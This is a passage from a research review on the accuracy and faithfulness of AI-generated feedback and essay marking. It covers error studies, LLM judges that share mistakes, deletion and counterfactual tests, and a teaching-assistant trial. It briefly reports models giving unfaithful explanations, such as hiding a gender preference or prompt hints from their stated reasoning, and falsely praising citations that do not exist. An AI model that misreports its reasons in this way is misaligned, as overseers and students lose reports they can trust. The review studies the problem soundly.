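The errors also clustered by task. Two of the 38 tasks accounted for at least 64 of the 167 errors, while 13 tasks had none. In one of the two, GPT-4 kept using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one. In the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable for children in the household as the number of children. A teacher who checks a few comments on every task would probably find such errors quickly, but one who samples only a few tasks could miss them.

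Most of the errors the researchers describe concern the statistics or the task, and few are misreadings of what the student wrote. One error that did affect GPT-4's judgment of students' own words occurred ten times. Students correctly wrote that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, and GPT-4 told them the right answer was 30 cents.

One author, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments, and another checked only those the first had flagged. They differed on eight and changed five. This second check could remove false alarms but not find errors the first reader had missed, and agreement was not measured across the full set. The true rate could therefore be higher than 7%, although the authors used a broad definition of error that included anything likely to confuse a beginner.

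*Stretching AI's reach* (Lo, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Hong Kong, has stronger evidence on agreement between raters. GPT-4 Turbo commented on 37 undergraduates' drafts of 1,500-word history reports, with one comment for each of nine rubric items. Two of the researchers independently compared all 333 comments with the drafts. Their intraclass correlation was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. They found 46 inaccurate comments (13.8%).

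The errors were concentrated in one rubric item:

| Part of the rubric | Comments | Inaccurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 148 | 10 | 7% |
| Organisation | 74 | 5 | 7% |
| Language | 74 | 2 | 3% |
| Referencing | 37 | 29 | 78% |

On referencing, the system typically praised citations as consistent when they were not, or praised a reference list that did not exist. The false praise often repeated the rubric's wording almost exactly. The prompt contained only the rubric's descriptions of top-level work, and Lo and colleagues suspect that the model used these as a template and described an ideal report instead of the student's.

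The prompt also told the model to support its comments with examples from the draft, but it did so in only 136 of the 333 comments. Of the comments with an example, 7% were inaccurate, compared with 19% of those without. This difference doesn't show that examples prevent errors, because most of the errors were in comments on referencing, which seldom included examples. But an example does make an error easier to spot, because a reader can check the comment against the quotation without opening the draft. For instance, one comment praised a student for a clear rationale for choosing a topic, but the sentence it quoted stated only the essay's aim.

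Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, collected 2,988 short appraisals from 283 students in Estonia. The students had asked a chatbot of their choice for feedback on weekly essays, usually ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at the time. Students' reports that the chatbot had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% of appraisals, in the twelfth of 13 assignments.

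GPT-5.4 sorted the appraisals by theme. Two researchers checked 25 of the appraisals and agreed with each other on 76% (kappa of 0.64). The peak of 19% is based on complaints, which nobody compared with the essays. Students can also overlook a misreading, especially of an essay they didn't write. An AI-text detector classed 28% of the essays as likely generated.

These percentages can't be compared directly, because Jia and colleagues judged sentences while the Munich and Hong Kong researchers judged whole comments, and the studies defined an error differently. In all of them, though, the average is a poor guide to accuracy on any particular criterion. The Hong Kong comments were 86% accurate overall, but nearly four in five of those on referencing were wrong.

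### Review before release

A second model can check each comment before the student gets it. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, earlier called Dean of LLM Tutors. A "tutor" model writes the feedback and a "dean" model reviews it. The dean can approve the feedback, choose among several versions or have a new one generated.

The dean rates feedback on 16 features, including three kinds of hallucination: conflicting with the student's work or the assignment, contradicting itself, and getting a fact about the world wrong.

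To test possible "deans", the models that review feedback, Qian and colleagues had eight models write feedback on 200 computer science submissions, and three researchers labelled the feedback. All three first labelled the same 16 comments, agreeing with a kappa of 0.64 across all the features, and then divided up the rest. The table shows how well some of the deans agreed with the human labels.

| Reviewer | Kappa, all 16 features | Kappa, hallucinations only |
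|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompt without examples | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| o3-pro, prompt with examples | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 100 human-labelled comments | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Human coders, on the 16 shared comments | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The trained GPT-4.1 is as good as a person on the overall figure, but on hallucinations, where a mistake does the most harm, its agreement with the human labels was about half as high as the coders' agreement with each other. Plain accuracy would also hide this weakness. Untrained GPT-4.1 gave the same hallucination labels as people 81% of the time, but a reviewer can reach a figure like that while catching very few hallucinations when most comments have none.

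Even the score for o3-pro may be too favourable. The coders could see hallucination labels from o3 and o3-pro while choosing their own, so the human standard was not fully independent of the models it was used to test.

Qian and colleagues then used the trained GPT-4.1 to review 2,000 comments by ten models. It flagged hallucinations in 0.5% of the comments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1% of those by GPT-4.1 and 19.5% of those by GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model. The gap between large and small models is big enough to be believable, but the rates near zero are less believable because the reviewer was itself a version of GPT-4.1 and its hallucination labels often differed from people's.

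The 200 labelled comments were also about artificial submissions, which a language model wrote in imitation of real ones to protect students' privacy. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *SCALEFeedback* that these imitations earned substantially higher marks on average than the originals and included fewer extreme cases. If feedback on weak work contains more errors, as it did in Munich, the labelled sample had too few of the submissions for which feedback most needs checking.

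### When the judge misreads the text in the same way

The newest figures look much better. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models comment on essays by American middle and high school students and compared the results with 3,021 comments by 61 teachers. They counted a comment as accurate if it was true of the writing and did not invent or misdiagnose a problem. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 100%, the four open models scored between 82% and 95%, and the teachers scored 88.6%.

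Models did almost all the judging. Three small ones (GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) rated each comment, and Claude Sonnet 5 decided most of the cases where they disagreed. People examined 200 disagreements to prepare Sonnet's instructions. They later reviewed 5,000 cases where Sonnet had overruled the majority, and agreed with Sonnet in 96% of them. But when all three small models accepted a comment, it received no further review.

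The researchers found that judges had accepted comments that called something missing when it was elsewhere in the essay. If all three judges overlook the same passage, no disagreement triggers a review, and the false comment counts as accurate. The 100% therefore means that the judges found no errors, though they may have missed some.

The judges also undervalued the teachers' comments. They rejected terse but legitimate corrections such as "comma after to", friendly personal remarks, and correct comments about contradictions visible only in the full essay. Some of the teachers' comments were faulty, including one that said only "same comment as earlier", but part of the gap between 88.6% and 100% reflects the judges' preference for comments written the way models write them. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) similarly reports that models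 rated detailed, comprehensive feedback more highly than learners did.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges lets through 20% of false comments. If their mistakes are independent, all three will let through only 0.8% of false comments (0.2³). If they all miss the same ones, the figure stays at 20%, even though a unanimous verdict looks more convincing than a single one.

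Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found strong signs of shared mistakes in a related task. They had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnose 100 wrong answers from online maths tutoring. For each answer, the models chose among five kinds of difficulty, such as a conceptual gap or a slip in calculation, or marked the dialogue as having too little information.

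| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| A model and the final human labels | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Two researchers, before discussion | 0.59 |

The models agreed with each other much more than with people, and they all tended to see conceptual gaps that the researchers did not. Using a newer Gemini model with maximum reasoning made no difference. The researchers had deliberately included many hard cases and disagreed among themselves on 29 of the 100 before settling on final labels, so a model that departs from those labels isn't always wrong. Still, the agreement between models from three different companies did not prove that they were right.

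Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in reviews of scientific papers. Criticisms by two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. That overlap includes correct criticisms, so it measures similarity rather than shared error, but it suggests that a panel of models gives fewer independent views than it has models.

If the student had added "Almond farms will make less on every litre" to the almond answer, a model that didn't connect this with bearing a tax would write that the producers' side was missing. A judge that read the sentence the same way would approve the comment. Asking the judge to search for a passage that refutes the comment makes it more likely to catch the error, but it would still miss the sentence if it didn't recognise it as a refutation.

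### What people's labels add

Measuring how many false comments a judge misses requires human labels, including labels for comments the judge did not flag. Suppose a program writes 1,000 comments, the judge flags 60, and a teacher who reads those 60 finds that 40 are false. At least 4% of the comments are then false, but the true share could be higher because nobody has checked the other 940.

Suppose the teacher also reads 100 comments chosen at random from the 940 that the judge passed, and finds five false ones. Five per cent of 940 is 47. Adding the 40 false comments that the judge caught gives an estimated total of 87, or 8.7% of the 1,000 comments, so the judge caught less than half of the estimated total.

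A sample of 100 comments gives only a rough estimate. If the teacher finds five errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and if the teacher finds none, it could still be as high as 3%. The teacher can narrow the range by checking a larger sample or by checking more of the comments most likely to be wrong, such as claims about omissions, praise for something the student did "throughout", and feedback on weak answers. Including extra risky comments would make the program look worse than it is, so the teacher has to calculate the error rate for each group separately before combining the rates.

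The people who label the sample need the student's full text, and they should label each comment before they see the judge's verdict on it. At least two of them should label some of the same comments. If they often disagree about whether a comment is true, the definition of an error needs revision before anyone uses it to test a judge.

Agreement between human annotators also provides a fair standard for a model used as a judge. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* uses a procedure called the Alt-Test, which leaves out one of three human annotators at a time and checks whether the model's labels match those of the other two better than the missing annotator's did. The model qualifies as a replacement if its labels match better in more than half of these comparisons. A model passed this test for sorting comments by type. It would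 need a separate test for judging whether comments are true, since being able to recognise a comment about grammar is little evidence that a model can notice a sentence in the student's text that the comment overlooked.

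## Checking that the quoted passage decided the score

A reader of the almond answer can confirm that the student wrote "the two are substitutes", but not that the answer got the point because of those words. Testing that requires changing the text and seeing whether the score changes.

An explanation can be useful even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how it reached its answers. Similarly, a program's explanations may help a teacher catch more wrong scores even if none of them gives the real reason for a score.

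*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation unsound if it cites something that did not influence the answer, and incomplete if it omits something that did. In an example from the paper, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and still preferred the woman in 70% after researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations never gave gender as a reason. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews other experiments in which models relied on hints in the prompt but left them out of their written reasoning.

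The comment on the almond answer is unsound if sentence 3 made no difference to the score, and incomplete if the program also gave credit for length.

### Deleting the quoted passage

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures of how much a passage influenced a model's decision. In the formulas below, f is the probability that the model gives to its original judgement, here "criterion A is met", x is the student's full text and the span is the quoted passage:

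comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the span)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(span alone)

Suppose a program gives these probabilities for the almond answer:

| Text the model receives | Probability of "criterion A is met" |
|---|---|
| All four sentences | 0.80 |
| Sentences 1, 2 and 4 | 0.15 |
| Sentence 3 alone | 0.75 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, so the model depended heavily on sentence 3. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. Despite the name, a low value is good here, because it means sentence 3 alone produces almost the same judgement as the whole answer. Together, these results support the comment that credits sentence 3.

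If the probability without sentence 3 were 0.78, comprehensiveness would be only 0.02, and the explanation would look unsound. If sentence 3 alone gave 0.30, sufficiency would be 0.50, which suggests that other parts of the answer contributed and the explanation is incomplete. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which means that the model's confidence in the score rose when the passage cited as the reason for it was removed.

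Developers cannot see the probabilities of some commercial models, but they can run the same judgement 20 times and use the share of runs that end in "met" as an estimate. With so few runs, a true probability of 0.80 will often come out as 0.70 or 0.90, so a developer can detect a drop of 0.65 but not one of 0.02.

A deletion test also needs a comparison, because removing any text might change the score a little. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that removing the words that a method called LIME ranked as important lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for words chosen at random. Removing the words ranked as important by the model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that many researchers had read as explanations, lowered it by 0.129. Although the words ranked by attention had less effect than LIME's, they agreed better with the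 passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect).

The test can fail when a student repeats a point. Suppose the student adds a fifth sentence, "Oat milk can take the place of almond milk." If the program deletes only sentence 3, the probability may stay near 0.80 because the new sentence makes the same point. Sentence 3 would seem irrelevant, and so would the new sentence if the program deleted only that one. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests assume each part of a text contributes independently, an assumption they do not endorse. The practical remedy is to group the passages that make the same point and delete them together.

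### Adding the missing point

Deletion tests cannot check the comment on criterion B, "You have not yet said who, apart from shoppers, bears the tax." The program's reason is an omission, so there is no passage to delete. The fitting test adds the missing point and watches whether the judgement changes. A tester could add "Growers will earn less, because they can't pass on the whole tax" and, in a separate copy, an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The results might look like this:

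| Text the model receives | Probability of "criterion B is met" |
|---|---|
| The original answer | 0.10 |
| With the sentence about growers' earnings | 0.85 |
| With "Almond trees grow best in places with long, dry and sunny summers" | 0.12 |

These figures would support the comment. The test with the irrelevant sentence rules out that the program simply gives longer answers higher scores. If the sentence about growers had raised the probability only to 0.15, either the score depended on something else or the program failed to detect the point in that wording. Testing a second wording would help to tell which.

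This test is especially relevant to students because it checks whether following the advice would earn the point. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) applied a similar test to models' explanations of why they had denied a request, checking whether changing exactly the facts an explanation named would get the request allowed. Many denials had several reasons, so an explanation could name a true one and still give advice that failed.

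Marking has the same problem. A student who mentions neither the buyers' nor the producers' share of the tax might receive the comment "You haven't said that producers bear part of it." The comment is true, and the missing point did count against the student, but adding only that point would not satisfy criterion B.

The researchers also had three model judges each rate 2,800 of these explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated the explanations whose advice worked from the rest. The chance that a judge rated a working explanation above one that didn't work was only 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing would give 0.50. One judge reached 0.97 when asked instead whether changing the named facts would change the outcome. The wording of the question therefore matters a great deal, but the researchers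 could identify a good judge only because they had tested whether the advice worked.

### Keeping the edited text natural

One objection to these tests is that cutting sentences out of an essay produces a text that no student would write. In the almond answer, sentence 3 reads, "Some will switch to oat milk, because the two are substitutes." A reader who sees only this sentence can't tell who "some" are or what the other milk is, because both are in sentence 2. A model might give the sentence a low probability because of this missing context. Deleting a sentence from the middle of an argument can also lower a score for organisation, whatever the sentence's content.

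The usual response is to make the smallest edit that removes the point and keeps the text fluent. *iFlip* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual example" for a minimally edited text that changes a model's prediction. For criterion A, a tester could replace sentence 3 with "Some will still buy it each week, because they like it." The new sentence has the same number of words and fits the text around it, but it no longer mentions anyone switching to oat milk. If the judgement then changes to "not met", broken text is unlikely to be the cause.

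Fluent edits can still change more than the tester intended. The replacement above also adds a claim that some shoppers will keep buying almond milk, which might affect another criterion. Making several different edits helps, as does including one that should make no difference, such as "Some will change to oat milk, since either one can replace the other." If the probability falls after that edit too, the program may depend on the word "substitutes" and miss the same idea in other words.

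Developers can also have the model propose the edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes whether the proposed edit changes the model's prediction from whether it changes the evidence that people consider relevant. An edit that deletes every long word might lower a score without changing the economics. That would be an important finding about the program, but it would not help the student improve the argument.

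Luo and colleagues use deletion to prevent hidden influences instead of detecting them. Their method removes everything in the input that the model's explanation did not mention, then asks the model the question again in a new conversation. They tested this on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. With Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between the real influence of each part of the question and the credit it received in the explanations rose from 0.27 to 0.87. Telling the model to ignore the hint raised the correlation only to 0.48.

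For marking, this method would work well on information that should not count, such as a student's name, but it is less suitable for the essay itself. If the explanation cites only sentence 3, removing the rest leaves it unclear what "the two" refers to, and a student may lose credit for a good point that the explanation omitted.

### What changed the scores in experiments

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, edited whole essays to find out which qualities scoring models respond to. They took three broad criteria (accuracy, complexity of language, and organisation) from the rubrics of major English tests and changed one at a time in 1,100 TOEFL essays and 2,568 essays by school students learning English. GPT-4 Turbo corrected errors or rewrote essays in more complex or simpler language, while ordinary software added mistakes and shuffled sentences.

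The table shows the average change in the TOEFL essays' scores, which range from 1 to 5. The researchers had trained BERT, an older kind of language model, on 9,900 scored essays. GPT-4 had no such training.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.92 |
| Add spelling mistakes | −0.92 | −0.80 |
| Swap words within sentences | −1.26 | −0.80 |
| Make the language more complex | +0.42 | +0.66 |
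| Make the language simpler | −0.69 | −0.24 |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.01 | −0.29 |

BERT agreed with the human scores much better than GPT-4 did, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.74 compared with 0.38. But BERT gave an essay almost the same score after its sentences were shuffled. If a program had written "You lose marks for organisation" beside BERT's score, the comment might have been true of the essay, but organisation could hardly have been the reason for the score.

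Wang and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each edited essay was to the original, on a scale where 1 is identical. Corrected essays scored 0.94, but those edited to use more complex language scored only 0.76, so some of the gain from complex language may have come from changes in content. They did not try to edit content separately, because changing what an essay argues also changes its language. Their results therefore cover criteria such as spelling and organisation better than criteria such as A and B.

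Wang and colleagues also tested whether the edits affected GPT-4's comments. Three annotators compared the feedback on 200 essays with the feedback on edited versions, without seeing the essays. They detected the more complex language every time, added spelling mistakes in 68% of cases, and sentences shuffled across the essay in only 20%. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of these essays were already loosely organised, so GPT-4 criticised the organisation of both versions. All the models in this study are now old, but the method needs only a model's scores and comments, so a school could apply it to a current program.

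A more recent study, *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the passages that models name as important affect their scores. It used transcripts of American maths lessons, which experts had rated from 1 to 7 for how well the teacher gave feedback. Nine language models scored 1,230 transcript segments and listed the ten sentences that had most influenced each score. The researchers then deleted those sentences one at a time and had the same model score the segment again.

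For Qwen3 235B, the largest of the nine models, deleting a named sentence lowered the score by an average of 0.039 points, or about 0.4 points over ten sentences. Deleting random sentences of similar length had almost no effect. For Mistral Small, the most accurate model, deleting a named sentence lowered the score by only 0.003 points, compared with 0.002 for a random one.

These averages probably understate the effects, because deleting an example of good feedback should lower the score and deleting an example of poor feedback should raise it, so the two cancel out. The scores that the study tried to explain were also inaccurate. Always guessing the middle rating would have produced a smaller average error than any of the nine models did.

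Bueno and colleagues compared the models' lists with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each sentence contributes to a score by calculating the score with different combinations of sentences. They applied SHAP to smaller scoring models they had trained on the experts' ratings. On average, only one or two of the ten sentences SHAP chose were also on a language model's list. Deleting SHAP's sentences changed the smaller models' scores more than deleting the language models' choices did, partly because only SHAP had access to those scores. The researchers also acknowledge that deleting sentences disrupts the flow of a lesson, which may affect language models most.

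### Inside the scoring model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can change those directly and leave the essay as it is. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, did this with 25 open models as they scored writing from an English test for Taiwanese college students. The test has six criteria, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. The experiment had three steps:

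1. A language model rewrote 26 strong responses so that each version was worse on just one criterion, which gave 104 versions. Two trained raters correctly identified the criterion in every one.
2. For each criterion, the researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal numbers for the strong responses and for the weakened ones. They call this difference the criterion's direction.
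3. They added a direction to the model's internal numbers while it scored a weakened response, and measured how far the score rose.

Five of the six directions raised the score on their own criterion by 0.17 to 0.36 of a point, but they were almost interchangeable. Adding the direction that matched the weakened criterion, such as the grammar direction for a response with weakened grammar, raised the score by only 0.0074 of a point more than adding a mismatched one. That difference is less than 2% of the matching direction's total effect, and it should be larger if a model handled the criteria separately. The directions were also almost interchangeable in the seven models that agreed best with human raters.

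Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may merge criteria that are separate in the rubric, or may have learned the halo effect, a human habit of letting an overall impression affect the mark for every criterion. The researchers had only overall human scores, so they could not tell which explanation is right.

The finding is limited evidence about feedback programs. The models were small, had no training in following instructions and mostly agreed poorly with human scores (the median correlation was 0.41). The experiment also measured changes only in the overall score, so it does not show how a model would mark grammar alone. A human marker might well give an ungrammatical essay a higher overall score for better vocabulary too. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt comments that attribute a lost overall mark to one criterion, such as "You lost a mark for cohesion".

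*EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a model's belief about the final mark changes as it reasons, and uses this to find the steps where the reasoning goes wrong. It then revises only those steps, using a rubric checklist, and trains the model on the revised reasoning. This worked better than standard training methods on two sets of real exam answers. The same tracking could show whether a model had settled on a mark before it wrote the quotation.

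### Agreement with human markers

Many evaluations compare a model's scores or reasons with a person's, without testing what caused the model's score. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven models score emails that 30 American college students wrote for a Chinese exam task. They then used cosine similarity to measure how similar each model's reasons were to those of one human rater.

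If similar reasons led to similar scores, the reasons should have been most alike where the scores matched. They were not:

| Model | Similarity when the scores matched | Similarity when the scores differed by one point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

With 30 emails, the small differences in this table may be chance. The measure is also crude, because it can miss a "not" that reverses the meaning. Even a perfect match would show only that the model wrote what the rater wrote, and both could have left out what decided the score.

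Agreement on scores has the same weakness. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports on a year of using AI judges at No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools. The company uses comparative judgement, in which a judge decides which of two pieces of writing is better overall, without a rubric, and an algorithm turns many such decisions into a scale (No More Marking, *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*).

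Two human judges choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and an AI judge agrees with a human 82% to 83% of the time. Christodoulou and Wheadon also report that the AI judges' results show children's writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected, and they conclude that the AI judges broadly value the same things as people. Christodoulou reviewed the biggest disagreements and found that most were human errors, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

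This is good evidence that the AI judges' decisions are often right, but weak evidence of what those decisions are based on. Christodoulou and Wheadon give the extreme example of an AI that measures only length, which would be highly consistent but a poor measure of quality. Older children tend to write more, so improvement with age does not rule out some reliance on length. Christodoulou has tried and failed to think of a way to trick the judges into giving undeserved marks, but the company has not yet run the systematic attacks it is planning. The models in the OpRaise study of university marking, by contrast, tended to reward longer essays.

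An editing test would suit comparative judgement well. The company could enter an essay twice, once as written and once padded with text that adds no content, have judges compare each version with the same other essays, and see which version they prefer more often.

### Whether human markers' quotations explain their marks

Human markers may also choose their quotations mainly to justify a mark they have already decided on. Talsania and colleagues make this claim in their study of tutors marking stories, citing the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often cannot accurately report what drove their judgements.

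The tutors marked each story on ten criteria, for a total of 40 marks, and linked passages to the criteria. Removing cited passages barely changed the score that the researchers calculated from these records, whereas removing a whole criterion could change it a lot. They concluded that the score depended on the criteria rather than the cited passages.

Much of this contrast follows from their formula. For each criterion, the formula gives every cited passage the same score, the tutor's mark divided by the maximum, and then averages these scores. One tutor cited four passages about the characters in a story and gave a third of the available marks, so the average is (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) ÷ 4 = ⅓. Without one of the passages, it is (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) ÷ 3, which is still ⅓. Removing a passage can't change the result unless it is the only one left, however much it influenced the tutor.

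Removing all the passages for a criterion sets its value to zero in the formula, just as removing the criterion does, so the asymmetry is partly built in. The data also contribute, because some criteria affected the score far more than others. Removing the criterion for description lowered the calculated score by an average of 34%, while removing the one for the opening, the ending or the plot typically lowered it by less than 1%. But Talsania and colleagues report no figures for removing passages, so readers cannot check how small that effect was.

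The size of the dataset is also unclear. The paper describes 400 records of 100 stories, but its analysis of how much of the variation in scores comes from the stories and how much from the tutors covers only 50 stories, ten tutors and 183 gradings. Talsania and colleagues do not explain the difference. The smaller counts follow from the reported degrees of freedom, which are 49 for stories, 9 for tutors and 124 for the remainder. The first two are each one less than the number of groups, and the sum of all three is one less than the number of gradings.

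In a separate analysis that does not depend on the formula, the researchers tried to predict each story's total score from the number of passages the tutor had cited for each criterion. These counts explained only 16% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.16), so the number of citations is a poor guide to the score. This is unsurprising, because tutors cite passages for weaknesses as well as strengths, and one serious flaw can outweigh several good sentences. The result does not show whether the content of a cited passage influenced the tutor.

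Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not identify what caused the tutors' decisions, because the original scores stay fixed throughout. To find the causes, researchers would have to give some tutors a story with a certain passage and others the same story without it. Each version needs different tutors, because a tutor who had read one version would remember it when marking the other. If removing the passage lowers the mark by half a standard deviation, the study needs about 64 tutors per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer can run the same test on a model in minutes, because nothing carries over from one conversation to the next.

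### Whether models should meet a higher standard

In a 2020 book, Christodoulou considered the possibility that human markers are as much of a "black box" as AI. If human markers cannot be sure of their own reasons, it may seem unfair to require more of a model. On this view, a model should pass the same tests as a teacher, which are whether its marks are accurate and its comments true and useful. Also requiring proof of why its marks are right could exclude a program that marks more accurately than the people it would assist.

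The argument for a stricter standard is that a model's mistakes are more systematic than a teacher's. A teacher who unknowingly rewards length affects a few classes, but a widely used program with the same bias affects every student who uses it, and they can all learn to exploit it. Testing a program is also far easier than testing a person, so a developer who hasn't done it has less excuse.

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), from England's exams regulator, notes that even experts find it difficult to explain how a language model arrives at a particular mark, and that people currently expect trained human examiners to be involved. AQA's *AI and reviews of marking*, from an English exam board, says that anyone who reviews a disputed mark must be able to explain the decision, and that AI struggles to do this. Human reviewers may misreport their reasons too, but they can reread the answer,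 respond to a student's objection and take responsibility for changing the mark.

The stricter standard makes most sense where a score has consequences. Before a program explains exam marks to students, its developer should test it on a sample of answers by deleting the passages it cites and adding the points it lists as missing, then publish how often the marks changed as the explanations implied. A program that has not passed these tests can still show its quotations if it labels them "evidence for this criterion" rather than "the reason for your score".

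## How teachers review and correct the model's evidence and comments

Many schools have a teacher review the program's evidence and comments before the student sees them. The teacher can correct the feedback a particular student is about to receive, whereas testing the program on a sample of answers only shows how often it goes wrong. FeedbackWriter, the system from the economics course, is useful for studying this review because Lu and colleagues logged what the teaching assistants did with each suggestion.

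### What the assistants needed

Before they built the system, Lu and colleagues had five experienced assistants compare their own comments on essays with comments by GPT-4o. The comparison exposed mistakes by both the assistants and GPT-4o. Two assistants found that they had missed students' errors, and two found that they had missed evidence that a student had met a criterion. The assistants also interpreted the rubric differently. For a criterion that asked for a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution, one assistant expected the student to explain why the solution would work, while another was satisfied if the student named a solution.

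The assistants found it tiring to search each essay for the relevant sentences, and they kept three or four browser tabs open for the rubric, meeting notes and old comments. They also struggled to write questions that guide a student without giving away the answer.

*Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4o's errors in these sessions. The model often misjudged terms that the rubric did not define, such as "demand" (how much people would buy at every possible price) and "quantity demanded" (how much they buy at one price). It rejected correct answers in unexpected words, such as a fall in demand described as a leftward shift of the demand curve. It could also be too lenient, as when it accepted a correct mention of a "binding" minimum wage but the assistant wanted the student to explain how binding and non-binding minimums differ.

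Commenting on one criterion at a time caused a different problem. GPT-4o advised one student to mention that automation and labour are substitutes, but the essay showed no understanding of how the two are related, and adding the phrase would not have fixed that.

Most of the assistants wanted to make their own judgement before looking at the model's. Two worried that reading and checking suggestions would add to their work.

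### What the assistant sees

In the finished system, GPT-4o finds the relevant sentences for each criterion, judges the essay against it and drafts a comment. It must write a reason before each judgement and is instructed to count a criterion as met only if all the required points and terms are present and correct. The comment offers praise if the criterion is met and otherwise gives a hint, usually a question about the gap. The prompt for the comment includes three sample questions from the instructors.

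The assistant sees the essay on the left, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and a box for each criterion on the right. Clicking a box scrolls the essay to its highlighted sentences. A checkbox shows the model's judgement, and if the assistant reverses it, the suggested comment switches between praise and a hint. A stock comment from earlier semesters appears next to the model's suggestion. The assistant can insert either comment, edit it, request another suggestion or write something new.

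The comment boxes start empty to discourage assistants from accepting suggestions without thinking, and no comment reaches the student unless the assistant inserts it. However, the checkbox is pre-filled with the model's judgement, so the design protects students better against false comments than against missing ones. If GPT-4o wrongly decides that the almond answer meets criterion B, a busy assistant may see the tick, leave the comment box empty and move on. The student then never learns that the answer omits the producers' side of the tax.

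### Rewriting the criteria for the model

The course's rubric was already detailed, but it relied on things the assistants knew from class. Lu and colleagues worked with the instructors to put this knowledge into the criteria. The table paraphrases five of their changes.

| Problem | Original criterion | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on what the class covered | Discuss the policy options from class | List at least two policies, such as legal standards, tradable permits or production quotas |
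| It contains an undefined term | Say why the public good has free-riders | Say why it has free-riders, meaning people who benefit without paying |
| It doesn't say where to look | Identify the decision-makers in the example | In the discussion of the article, identify the decision-makers who did not produce the socially ideal amount |
| It doesn't say how much detail to expect | Analyse welfare thoroughly | Explain why there is a deadweight loss (value that society loses) and why it is large |
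| It allows only one approach | Explain that farmers need water to produce | Show that farmers demand water, or analyse them as consumers of water |

The rewritten criteria are also easier for assistants to apply consistently. But the welfare criterion is narrower than the original. Unless other items cover the rest of the analysis, a student could meet the new version without analysing how the policy affects buyers and producers.

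Lu and colleagues refined the system with two instructors over two semesters, and the lead instructor had taught the course more than 50 times. A teacher with a new assignment has neither that much time nor old comments to draw on.

### The trial

Lu and colleagues tested FeedbackWriter in a University of Michigan course between January and April 2025. The course had 354 students in 11 sections, each with its own assistant. For each of two assignments, students wrote a first draft, received feedback and submitted a revised draft for a grade.

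On the first assignment, one group of assistants used FeedbackWriter and the other used a similar tool without the model's suggestions. The groups swapped tools for the second. Both groups had the rubric and the stock comments, but assistants without suggestions had to open them in a separate spreadsheet. All the assistants had earned an A or A+ in the course and completed a semester of training in giving feedback, so they were probably better prepared than most assistants.

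### What the assistants kept and changed

The assistants marked 703 essays with the model's suggestions and wrote 6,121 comments on them.

| Action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the model's judgement | 21,523 | 88.7% of judgements |
| Reversed the model's judgement | 2,747 | 11.3% of judgements |
| Inserted the model's comment | 3,141 | 51.3% of comments |
| Inserted a stock comment | 1,348 | 22% of comments |
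| Edited a comment after inserting it | 806 | 18% of inserted comments |
| Requested another suggestion | 230 | |
| Moved a highlight | 11 | |

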